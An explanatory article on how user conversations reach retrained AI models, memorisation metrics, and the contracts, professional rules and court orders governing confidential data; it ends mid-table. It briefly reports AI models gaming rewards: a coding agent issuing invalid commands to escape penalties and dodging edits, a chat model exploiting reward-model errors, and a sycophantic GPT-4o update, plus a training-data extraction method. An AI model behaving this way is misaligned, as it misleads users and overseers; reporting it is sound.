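# Retraining deployed AI models on confidential professional conversations: memorisation, sycophancy and legal privilege

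## How a professional's conversation can end up in a model

Retraining a deployed AI model means using data from its use to change its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, or to train its successor. Chatbots, coding assistants and tools that draft doctors' notes all generate large amounts of this data: what people type, what the model answers, and what people then do with the answer. Many users are lawyers, physicians, engineers or scientists, and some of what they paste in belongs to a client, a patient or an employer. Whether a provider may train on it depends first on the type of account. OpenAI makes the usual distinction in *How your data is used to improve model performance*: it trains on conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and excludes business accounts by default.

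A lawyer in a contract dispute might paste into a chatbot a memo stating that the client would pay up to $4.2 million to settle, ask whether the case is strong, get an encouraging reply and click the thumbs-up. If the conversation is used to train a later model, that model may memorise the figure, and a stranger could then extract it. The thumbs-up may also make the model more likely to encourage lawyers whether or not their cases are strong. Even if the conversation is never used for training, the client may lose the legal protection that kept the memo out of the opponent's hands, because the lawyer shared it with an outside company.

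### Weights, fine-tuning and reward

A language model consists of billions of weights and the code that uses them to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the token that came next in a text becomes more probable. A trained model can reproduce some passages from its training data nearly word for word when a user supplies the right opening. OpenAI states in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that models keep no copies of their training data. That is a fair description of the model file, since nobody could open it and find a memo inside, but it doesn't rule out this kind of reproduction.

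Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The developer supplies a prompt and an answer to imitate, and the training raises the probability of that answer token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own responses to a prompt, a reward signal rates them, and the developer changes the weights to make highly rated responses more likely.

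No staff could rate millions of responses by hand, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version built for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model gives each of two replies a score r, and training minimises the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the other's. The trained reward model then rates responses in place of people.

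### Five routes into the weights

The simplest route is to train the model to imitate the transcript. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it". The model then learns from the words themselves, but how many of them it learns to predict depends on which text the developer sets as the target. The target can be the whole transcript, including the memo. If the developer has the model predict only the assistant's replies, the memo serves as input, and its wording becomes a target only where a reply repeats it, as an encouraging answer might well do by mentioning "your $4.2 million ceiling".

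Explicit ratings reach a model less directly, through a reward signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot gave to about one message in a thousand. Each of the million training examples contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label recording whether the user gave a heart. They then trained the chat model on this reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them. Pushing the score too far produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, notably in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew within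 days in April 2025 because the model had become too eager to please.

When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. The reward model trains on the text of the conversation and passes only a score to the chat model. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this indirect route affects memorisation. It counted a synthetic Python program as memorised if the model, shown its beginning, reproduced the continuation almost exactly and a control model that had never seen the program did not. The model memorised 17.6% of the programs when fine-tuned on them directly, and 0.9% when they were used to train the reward model instead.

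This reduction in memorisation depends on having a reward model between the users' ratings and the chat model. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which is simpler and cheaper. Pappu and colleagues tested one such method and found that 18.2% to 19.5% of the programs were memorised, about as many as with plain fine-tuning, although these runs used different models. A lawyer can therefore learn little about the risk from a provider's assurance that "we only use your ratings" unless the provider also explains how it uses them.

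Reinforcement learning also exposes the model to the prompt, which in the settlement example is the memo. Pappu and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of such prompts were memorised, even after 70 passes through the data. The more recent *From Representation to Readout* (2026) likewise found a far stronger trace of training examples after fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. But in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered, verbatim, some of the maths questions used in an openly available reasoning model's reinforcement learning. They gave the model the standard opening of a chat and let it continue 100,000 times. Their technique needs control over the formatting that surrounds a user's message, which closed commercial models do not normally allow.

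Implicit signals require no rating from the user. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate this in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In this case, the weights absorb only users' preferences about code that the model wrote.

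Users' follow-up messages provide much richer feedback than clicks. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classed 26.51% of user messages as renewed attempts with feedback ("shorter, please") and only 1.25% as praise, so a developer who used only praise would discard most of the feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on those corrections. The method computes how probable the model finds each token of its original reply, with and without the user's next message in the prompt. It treats tokens that become less probable when the message is added as mistakes, and training suppresses them. After training on 14,000 logged conversations, one mid-sized model improved on every benchmark tested, while a smaller one got slightly worse at maths and coding.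 The model isn't trained to imitate the user's message, but the message affects how training adjusts the probability of each token in the reply.

A professional's edits can also end up in a model, because the corrected draft can become text that the next model is trained to imitate. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 de-identified patient encounters from a product that drafts clinical notes. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. The clinician may have seen a new lab result or spoken to the patient in a corridor. Fine-tuning on such notes risks teaching a model to invent plausible findings, and in a partly simulated experiment the researchers found that training on raw edits increased unsupported content. An edit can also compromise confidentiality by giving the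 provider a fact that the doctor never typed into a prompt.

Conversations can also reach a model through human reviewers. Nie and colleagues report that annotators at Meta saw the conversation history and the latest reply, then answered set questions about it, ranked it against an alternative, or rewrote it. A ranking passes on the reviewer's preference, and a rewrite passes on the reviewer's words, with the user's conversation as the prompt. In either case another person has read the conversation, even if it is never used for training. OpenAI tells consumer users that authorised staff may access content to improve its models unless the user has opted out, and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed.

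Developers also make synthetic examples out of real ones. In Meta's pipeline, a model wrote several new replies to a real user's prompt, the reward model scored them, and the best one became a training example if its score cleared a threshold. The user's text stayed in the example. A developer can rewrite the prompt too, but the new version may keep confidential details. For example, a memo about an invented manufacturer still discloses a client's settlement limit if it keeps the real figure of $4.2 million. Privacy filters may not catch that figure, because Meta's filters screen for high-risk identifiers and OpenAI's aim to reduce personal information, and a settlement limit is not either of these.

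### Where else the memo can sit

People often say a model "remembers" a conversation when none of its weights have changed. The $4.2 million figure can be stored in four places, and a stranger would get it from each in a different way.

| Place | What it holds | How someone else could see the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text the model processes for its current answer | By getting into that session |
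| Memory or document search | Saved notes and files that software copies into later prompts | By using the same account or shared workspace |
| Provider's logs | Stored prompts and replies | Through staff access, a breach or a court order |
| Weights | Numbers that training has shaped | By prompting the model until it reproduces the text |

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system in which staff correct the summary that a model writes during a call. The software immediately adds each correction to the next prompt, which changes the model's answers but not its weights. It also logs the versions before and after the edit, and the developers later fine-tune the model on the pairs that show a clear improvement. Staff who see the system pick up a correction within seconds cannot tell from this whether the correction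 will also be used for retraining.

Providers offer separate settings for chat history and training. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, ChatGPT users can turn off training and still keep their chat history, but the choice applies only to new conversations. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat keeps a conversation out of history, memory and training.

Logs deserve the most attention from a lawyer because they can be disclosed even if no training has happened. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic keeps a consumer user's data for 30 days if the user declines training and for five years if the user allows it. For a single document, a log is a more direct exposure than a trained model because it contains the memo exactly as the lawyer pasted it and can be read without clever prompting.

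### Confidential and privileged

Material is confidential if a duty, contract or court order forbids the person holding it to disclose it. Privileged material is a narrower class, which the law protects from compelled disclosure in legal proceedings. An American lawyer must keep confidential nearly everything learned while representing a client, including what a supplier's former employee says on the phone. Lawyer-client privilege does not cover that call because the former employee is not the client, and the opponent can question the former employee under oath. The lawyer's notes of the call may be protected separately as work product, which is material prepared in anticipation of litigation. A client's email that names a $4.2 million ceiling and asks for advice is both confidential and privileged.

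A surgeon owes the patient confidentiality, but US federal courts recognise no general doctor-patient privilege, so a federal judge can order the surgeon to produce the patient's chart. Many states grant such a privilege by statute. Federal courts do recognise a privilege for psychotherapy, because the Supreme Court held in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) that confidential communications between a licensed psychotherapist and a patient are privileged. A surgeon or psychotherapist who pastes patient notes into a chatbot may breach the duty of confidentiality, but in a federal case only the psychotherapist's patient could also lose a privilege.

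### Why developers want the data, and the loop it creates

Developers train on user interactions partly because some of the data they need exists nowhere else. When GitHub set out to predict a programmer's next edit, it found no dataset that recorded people editing live. It first trained on pull requests, the finished changes programmers submit for review, but the resulting model did worse than an ordinary language model. It tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that data from Microsoft employees later raised acceptance rates. Since April 2026, GitHub has trained on individual users' Copilot interactions unless they opt out. Anthropic gives broader reasons for asking consumer users for their data: more accurate detection of harmful content, and better coding, analysis and reasoning.

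Cursor has published the most detailed account of learning from live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a programmer's computer is far easier to simulate than the programmer. They therefore train Composer, the company's coding agent, on real sessions. They collect billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, convert users' reactions into rewards, compute new weights, test the result for regressions and release it. The cycle takes about five hours. In live comparisons, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but Cursor may not need large ones because it can repeat the cycle several times a day.

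Training also had two larger side effects. The team had at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a penalty. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not punish code it didn't write. The developers noticed both problems and changed the reward. Without a change, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply.

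A feedback loop underlies both episodes. A model's output influences what users do, their actions become data that shapes the next model, and that model's output reaches users in turn. A lawyer who reads an encouraging answer may write a bolder letter, accepting the model's draft with light edits. The provider sees that acceptance as further evidence that the encouragement was right.

Meta's developers had a related problem with the twelfth version of their chat model. It won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor on user traffic, as judged by the reward model, but only 43.7% on internal conversations. With real users, a measure of how many people engaged barely changed, and a measure of how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

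Jackson and colleagues think live use corrects such errors better than simulation does, because people with work to finish complain when the tool fails. That is plausible for code, where errors often show up quickly and visibly. The lawyer's thumbs-up reaches the provider in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether the case was strong, and if the parties settle, no court will decide it.

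## What permits or forbids training on professional conversations

Whether a provider may train on a lawyer's memo depends mainly on its contract with the account holder. Professional rules, health privacy law and court orders add limits, but most of these bind the professional, not the provider. A lawyer can therefore breach a duty to a client by pasting in a memo, even if the provider is allowed to train on it under terms the client has never seen.

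### Consumer accounts

OpenAI trains on conversations by default on its paid Plus and Pro plans as well as its free one, according to the November 2026 version of its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. A lawyer who pays for either plan has to turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" to stop the training.

Engineers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also have to check "Include environments", which is separate from the main training setting and controls whether OpenAI may train on additional context from their coding environments. During security researchers' sessions under Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, OpenAI may use content from a personal account to improve its models even when the main setting is off. OpenAI says this helps to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

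The lawyer's thumbs-up would also override the opt-out. Under OpenAI's August 2026 terms, when a user who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, which here includes the memo. The version dated 13 March 2026 did not mention this exception, so a lawyer who relied on that version would have had no warning. The practice may still have predated the August terms.

Deleting a conversation may not keep it out of a training set. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of 10 September 2026, the company removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it needs them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. The de-identification exception applies to users who allow training. A lawyer who regrets pasting in a memo has to delete the chat as well as opt out, and may be too late if OpenAI has already de-identified it.

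Other large providers have made a similar distinction. In 2025, Google warned users in the privacy notice for its consumer Gemini app not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Google could keep chats for up to three years once reviewers had read them, even if the user deleted them. Microsoft also trained on consumer Copilot conversations that year unless users opted out, but it excluded people who signed in with a work account.

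*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) systematically compares the policies of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The comparison used a list of questions based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies often lacked essential information about how the companies used the data. Studying policies can show only which rights a company reserves, and a company might use fewer conversations than its terms allow.

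The finding still holds for OpenAI's consumer accounts in late 2026. Anthropic joined the group with its August 2025 update. Before then, it trained on consumer chats only if the user agreed to it or rated an answer, or if its safety systems flagged the conversation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, followed with Copilot in April 2026. A professional who checked a provider's terms two years ago may now be subject to different ones.

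### People who read the conversations

As of December 2026, even after a user opts out of training, OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside service providers read their conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support or handle legal matters.

In September 2026, Constantin drew attention to the scale of OpenAI's human review in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes a programme in which contractors read anonymised conversations to evaluate models. OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible. This is hard to avoid with a legal memo, because removing the lawyer's name from the account leaves the parties' names in the text.

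Two ChatGPT users then filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about privacy, because outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent. The case is at an early stage. OpenAI discloses that service providers may read content, so the dispute may depend on whether a help page is enough to obtain consent. Constantin notes that the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects the data has the duty to tell users.

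A separate suit accuses Otter.ai of training its meeting transcription tool on users' conversations. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* discusses it alongside a complaint that a notetaking bot from another company, Granola, joined video calls without the participants' knowledge. No court has established either claim. But the suits point to a weakness in relying on account settings, because a notetaker transcribes everyone on the call, and a client or witness without an account has no setting to turn off.

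### Business accounts

By default, OpenAI excludes from training any data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and ChatGPT for Healthcare, as well as text sent through its API, the interface that lets other software use its models. The exception for feedback buttons appears only in OpenAI's terms for individuals, so the lawyer's thumbs-up on a business account should not send the memo to training.

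An organisation can change that default. OpenAI lets API customers share feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, or inputs and outputs, and may use what they share to train future models. Customers can choose to share for a single project or the whole organisation. An engineer at a company that builds its own tools on the API may not know what the administrator has chosen, and has to ask.

A promise not to train "by default" is also weaker than a prohibition, such as the one in Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, which stated that the company may not train models on customer content from its services. The difference has little practical effect while nobody changes a setting, but it matters when a court order requires the contract itself to forbid training, as one in Colorado now does.

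Retention differs between business plans too. In January 2026, OpenAI listed control over data retention as a feature of Enterprise, Edu and ChatGPT for Healthcare, but not of ChatGPT Business. OpenAI says chats stay in a user's account until the user deletes them, although the owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a limit of 90 days or more. A five-lawyer firm on ChatGPT Business would keep its conversations out of training but would have to rely on each lawyer to delete them. Some API customers can arrange zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store prompts and outputs, subject to exceptions.

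Many professionals buy a legal research tool or a clinical notetaker from a vendor that sends their text to another company's model. The professional's contract with the vendor and the vendor's contract with the model developer then both matter, because the developer's promise not to train on the text does not stop the vendor from training its own model on it.

### What lawyers and scientists owe to others

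The American Bar Association addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their binding rules for lawyers on the association's model rules. "Self-learning" tools learn from what users enter, and their output could disclose one client's information to somebody else. Under the opinion, a lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool.

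To get that consent under the opinion, the lawyer has to explain why the tool is useful, which information it will receive, what the risks are and how others might use the information against the client. A general sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. In the settlement example, the lawyer would need to tell the client that the memo contains the most the client would pay, and that a future model might repeat that figure.

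The opinion also does not treat a tool as safe merely because only one firm uses it. If a firm trains a model on its own files, a lawyer working for one client might receive an answer that draws on another client's secrets, even though the firm has promised to keep the two teams apart. Lawyers also have to understand a tool's terms and privacy policy, or consult someone who does, before they enter client information. They still have to do this when they use a business account, although the account makes the assessment easier.

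Under stricter guidance on public chatbots, updated in 2025, judges in England and Wales should treat anything they enter as published to all the world, whatever the provider's training settings. This overstates what usually happens to a conversation, but the rule is much easier to follow than one that depends on reading contracts.

Scientists' duties vary more, because many come from employers, funders and journals. Since June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them. Applicants' unpublished ideas are confidential during review, and a reviewer who pasted one into a chatbot would have disclosed it even if no model was trained on it. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. If an employer lets its engineers enter trade secrets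 into consumer chatbot accounts, an opponent in court could argue that it did not take such measures.

### Patient data

In the United States, the main federal limits on patient data come from HIPAA, the health privacy law that covers most healthcare providers and insurers, as well as vendors that handle patient records for them. A clinic needs a business associate agreement with such a vendor before giving it identifiable records, and the vendor may use those records only as the agreement and the HIPAA rules permit.

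A vendor can easily justify using a recording to draft a note for the clinic, but using it to improve a product for other clinics is harder to justify, because the vendor's agreement with the clinic generally cannot let it do anything the clinic itself could not lawfully do. HIPAA makes an exception for the vendor's own management and administration, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers product improvement. A cautious vendor either gets the patients' written authorisation or de-identifies the records first.

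HIPAA does not cover de-identified data, so it does not require a vendor to get the patient's consent before training on it. The vendor may de-identify records only if its agreement with the clinic allows this, and it must use one of two methods. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, contact details, most dates and small geographic areas, provided it does not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small.

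Both methods concern the patient's identity and leave most of the medical content in place, which makes the data useful for training. But a neighbour may still recognise the patient from a note about a rare disease and an unusual farm accident. De-identification also doesn't protect a confidential research idea that a doctor dictates into the note.

OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says the company offers business associate agreements to ChatGPT for Healthcare customers and to healthcare customers of the API. It does not mention them for ChatGPT Business. By default, OpenAI does not train on the data of a small clinic on that plan, just as it does not train on a hospital's, but the clinic cannot infer from this that its doctors may enter patient records. A doctor who uses a personal account has neither this default nor an agreement.

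### Court orders

In American lawsuits, each side has to give the other relevant documents before trial, in a process called discovery. A protective order limits what the recipient may do with those documents. These orders have become the most direct legal restriction on AI training, but they apply to material received from the other side, not to a lawyer's own client files.

*4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026) groups the clauses that federal courts adopted between June 2025 and March 2026 into four types. Two further clauses appear in *Nevada Federal Court Bars Uploading Discovery Into Public AI Tools* (JetStream Security) and *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026).

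| Case and federal district | Material covered | When a party may use an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| *Jackson* and *Hernandez*, Western Washington, June and November 2025 | Protected material | When everyone who retains rights to the data has agreed to be covered by the order |
| *Fiorito*, Minnesota, July 2025 | Confidential data | Never, if it is a generative AI platform |
| *Jeffries*, Kansas, March 2026 | Everything produced in discovery | When the tool is closed and secure |
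| *Morgan*, Colorado, March 2026 | Confidential information | When the provider's contract forbids training, limits disclosure and allows deletion |
| *Tillman*, Kansas, March 2026 | Confidential information | After certifying deletion, access and security safeguards in writing |
| *Stansfield*, Nevada, April 2026 | Confidential discovery material | When a public tool can be configured to prevent training |

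One advantage of the Minnesota ban is that nobody can break it by misreading a contract. The law firm Fredrikson objects that it also stops parties from using secure tools to sort through huge sets of documents, which is where AI saves them the most money. The Washington clause allows such tools in principle, but Bush expects most commercial providers to refuse to be covered by an order in somebody else's case.

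The Colorado clause comes from *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing V2X, a former employer, for discrimination, and both sides appeared to be using AI. Morgan proposed allowing AI tools in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" if their terms of service did not permit training or human review. V2X proposed a longer clause that banned training and required checks on any other company that would receive the data. The court found Morgan's version too weak and V2X's over-engineered, so it wrote its own.

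Under that clause, nobody may enter confidential information unless the contract prohibits the provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model". The contract must also prohibit the provider from disclosing inputs to third parties, unless disclosure is essential to delivering the service and the third party accepts equivalent obligations. It must let the user have the information deleted on request, and the user must keep written proof of all these protections.

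"Storing" could mean any storage or only storage for training. The narrower reading seems better, since a right to deletion would be pointless if the provider could never store anything. The clause also drops the explicit ban on internal human review that Morgan had proposed. A provider might still comply if its own employees read conversations to investigate abuse. But it would struggle to argue that sending conversations to outside contractors for model evaluation is essential to the service.

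An opt-out setting is unlikely to satisfy the Colorado court. It told Morgan not to enter confidential information into standard ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or similar tools, and did not discuss whether changing the settings would matter. The Nevada order, to which the parties in *Stansfield v. IBM* agreed, allows public tools that can be configured to prevent training. A lawyer who opted out on a personal ChatGPT account could therefore have a reasonable argument for compliance in Nevada and almost none in Colorado, though clicking a feedback button could undo the Nevada argument.

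Older court orders that never mention AI may also apply. The Colorado court observed that its previous order prohibited disclosure in any fashion, and that sending information to a provider that stores it for its own purposes might already violate that order. The court also ordered Morgan to name any AI platform that had received V2X's confidential material, but accepted that work-product protection could cover other aspects of his AI use.

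### Data that nobody can recall

Five days before the Colorado ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas went further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, in which residents near a Kansas City chemical plant were suing several companies over the plant's emissions. The existing protective order already barred putting confidential documents into open AI tools, by which the court meant publicly accessible ones that may train on what users submit. At the companies' request, the court extended the ban to every document produced in discovery.

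The court's main reason was that such data is practically impossible to get back. Parties in large cases regularly hand over a privileged document by mistake and then demand its return. The companies argued that once a document had been used to improve an open tool, it could not be recovered, or deleted at the end of the case. The court was also concerned about data breaches affecting critical infrastructure and about European privacy law, which covers two of the companies. It feared that parties would hand over less if everything they produced could end up in a public chatbot.

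The companies submitted no statement from a technical expert. The court accepted their account partly because the residents called the danger speculative and never answered the account directly. The companies were right that a developer cannot find and remove a document from a model's weights the way it can delete a log. But their account is too broad, because an open tool does not absorb every document the moment it arrives, and a conversation from a user who has opted out may never reach a training set. *Jeffries* therefore decides who should bear the risk but provides little evidence of how large it is.

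As the residents pointed out, the order also has the odd result that a party may still post a non-confidential document on a public website but may not submit it to a public chatbot. The court replied that widely available AI tools can collect information and make it available on a scale not possible before. That distinction is fair for thousands of documents that nobody would bother to publish. It is less convincing for a document that somebody does publish, since AI developers also train on public websites.

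The original clause in the Kansas case lets a party train a tool on confidential information if the tool is used only for that lawsuit and the party destroys the information when the case ends. The court objected to training that puts one side's documents into a product for everyone else.

Some courts have been less willing to rewrite their standard orders. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California rejected the defendants' changes to that court's model protective order in *Litton v. Roblox*, according to Cimplifi's *Stepping Up to the Plate*.

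### When the files never leave the computer

The newest ruling, *Airbnb v. Tillman*, concerns an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself and can open files as it works. Alan Tillman, who was defending a trademark claim without a lawyer, kept Airbnb's confidential files in a folder on a personal hard drive and let Codex use that folder for work on the case. The protective order required a party to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting confidential material to an AI tool. Tillman had not done so, and argued that certification was unnecessary because "nothing has been uploaded".

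On 2 December 2026 the magistrate judge ruled that giving the program access to the files counted as submitting them. According to Robinson, Tillman had conceded that AI examined an expert's report. The ruling makes technical sense because, unless the model runs entirely on the user's own machine, an agent that reads a local file has to send the relevant text to the provider's servers, even if the file stays on the hard drive.

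Tillman said that the work had run on a ChatGPT account at the Business level or above, whose data OpenAI excludes from training by default. That was not enough, because the order also required other safeguards, including that the user could delete all confidential information from the tool. Tillman could erase the folder but could not vouch for the provider's retention and backup systems. Few lawyers could do so from personal knowledge either, so most would have to rely on the promises in the provider's contract.

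The court barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered the files moved out of the agent's reach during December, and made Tillman pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. It refused to ban AI from the whole case. Either side could still object to a district judge. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) had noted that the consequences of breaching such an order were unknown. This ruling provides one answer, but it does not resolve the hardest version of the problem, in which a provider has already trained on the documents.

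### Litigants without lawyers

Morgan and Tillman both represented themselves, and these clauses burden such litigants most. The Colorado court expected its clause to rule out most, if not all, free and cheap AI tools for confidential material, and acknowledged that "this type of restriction disadvantages pro se litigants", meaning people without lawyers. Accounts that qualify might be available only to organisations, or at a price an individual is unlikely to pay. In a footnote, the court asked how such people would keep up with large firms that spend thousands of dollars on secure AI.

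The court adopted the clause anyway because it considered the danger to confidential information real, but it tried to limit the harm the clause would do. Morgan could still use any AI tool for work that did not involve V2X's confidential information. The court also strongly cautioned both sides against marking too much as confidential. That warning matters because each document marked confidential unnecessarily is another that can't be used with the cheaper tools.

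The Kansas court in *Jeffries* was less receptive to a similar complaint. The residents said that losing open tools would raise their costs, but they gave no figures, and the court pointed out that the rule applied equally to both sides. The same rule still costs more for a side that does not already pay for a closed tool, although the residents at least had lawyers who could be expected to buy one.

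Tillman's case suggests that price may be only part of the difficulty. An individual litigant had a business account but still broke the order by misunderstanding what "submit" meant and being unable to certify how the provider handled its backups. A court could reduce both problems by listing acceptable products or by accepting a provider's standard contract as sufficient proof, but none of these orders does so.

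### The settlement memo on two accounts

If the lawyer pastes the memo with the $4.2 million ceiling into a personal ChatGPT Plus account and doesn't change the settings, OpenAI may train on the conversation. Under the ABA's opinion, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent first, and without it has probably breached the duty of confidentiality even if no model ever memorises the figure. Even if the lawyer had opted out beforehand, the thumbs-up would still have made the whole conversation available for training.

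OpenAI would not train on the memo by default, because the firm uses a ChatGPT Business account, and the thumbs-up should not change that. The lawyer still has to be satisfied with the terms on storage and access. A protective order would not normally restrict the lawyer's use of the memo, because it belongs to the lawyer's own client. If the lawyer adds the opponent's confidential sales figures to test whether $4.2 million is too much, an order like Colorado's would apply to those figures. The firm would then need a contract that forbids training on them, and written proof of that ban.

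## What it means for a model to memorise confidential text

Even if a provider trains its next model on the lawyer's memo, that model may retain nothing specific from it. Most training text has only a general effect, such as slightly improving the model's grasp of how lawyers write settlement memos. A model memorises a passage when it retains something specific to that passage that it would not have learned from similar text. Researchers measure this in three main ways, which often give conflicting results.

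### Continuing a passage from its opening

The simplest test gives the model the start of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, lists several ways to judge a match, from shared keywords to a long identical run of text. The choice can greatly change how much memorisation a test finds. Barbero and colleagues show a generated maths problem with the same question and correct answer as a training example, but different wrong options. The two texts scored 0.70 for similarity of characters, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9, and 0.99 for similarity of meaning. They estimate that matching characters undercounts this kind of recovery at least tenfold. A strict test would also miss a model that wrote "they'd go to 4.2m", even though this would reveal the confidential figure to the opponent.

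The test can also wrongly label text as memorised. If the memo ends with the firm's standard confidentiality notice, a model may complete the notice perfectly because thousands of public documents contain similar wording. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, measured how often this happens by comparing the probability of a suffix after its own prefix with its average probability after many unrelated prefixes from the training data. They treated a suffix as common if it was also likely after the unrelated prefixes. In the largest Llama and OPT models they examined, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test would label as memorised were common in this sense.

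### Comparing models trained with and without the text

Counterfactual memorisation deals with common text directly. It is the difference between a model's performance on a text when the training data included it and when the data did not:

mem(x) = average of L(A(S), x) over training sets S that contain x − average of L(A(S′), x) over training sets S′ that do not

Here x is the text, A is the training procedure, and L measures how well the resulting model predicts x. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced this score to ignore general knowledge. Suppose L is the probability of the correct continuation. Models trained on the memo might complete "the client would pay up to" with the right figure 30% of the time, and models trained without it 0.01% of the time, for a score of 0.2999. For the confidentiality notice, the two probabilities might be 95% and 94%,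 for a score of 0.01.

This is the most convincing of the three measures, but it also takes the most computation. Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain a small model 50 times to score 50 short passages, which no developer would do with a commercial model. Pappu and colleagues used a single control model, a compromise that takes less computation.

The result also depends on what the researcher removes. If the $4.2 million figure appears in 20 conversations, leaving out one changes little, because the model still learns the figure from the other 19. Each conversation then gets a low score even though the model can reproduce the client's secret. To measure the client's risk, a researcher would have to remove all 20.

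### Exposure of a secret

Exposure measures how far training has moved a secret up a list of possible values. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced it together with canaries, which are unique made-up strings that a researcher plants in the training data. After training, the researcher has the model score every possible value of the secret and sorts them by probability:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true value)

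If the settlement figure is one of 1,000,000 candidates and the model ranks it first, the figure's exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. If the model ranks it 1,000th, its exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses needed to reach the figure by working down the list. A randomly chosen secret that the model has never seen is equally likely to rank in either half of the list, so its median exposure is about 1 bit.

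Exposure can detect a leak long before the model would output the secret. A secret that ranks first may still not appear in an answer, because the model might not produce a figure at all. Exposure scores from different experiments are hard to compare because the maximum score depends on the number of candidates.

Exposure is also harder to interpret for real settlement figures, because lawyers tend to choose round numbers. If the realistic candidates are the 100 multiples of $100,000 up to $10 million, the maximum exposure is only 6.6 bits, and a model that never saw the memo might already rank $4.2 million highly. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing canaries at random. Anyone measuring the exposure of a real figure would need to compare it with the figure's exposure in a model trained without it.

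| What the later model does | Verbatim continuation | Counterfactual memorisation | Exposure of the figure |
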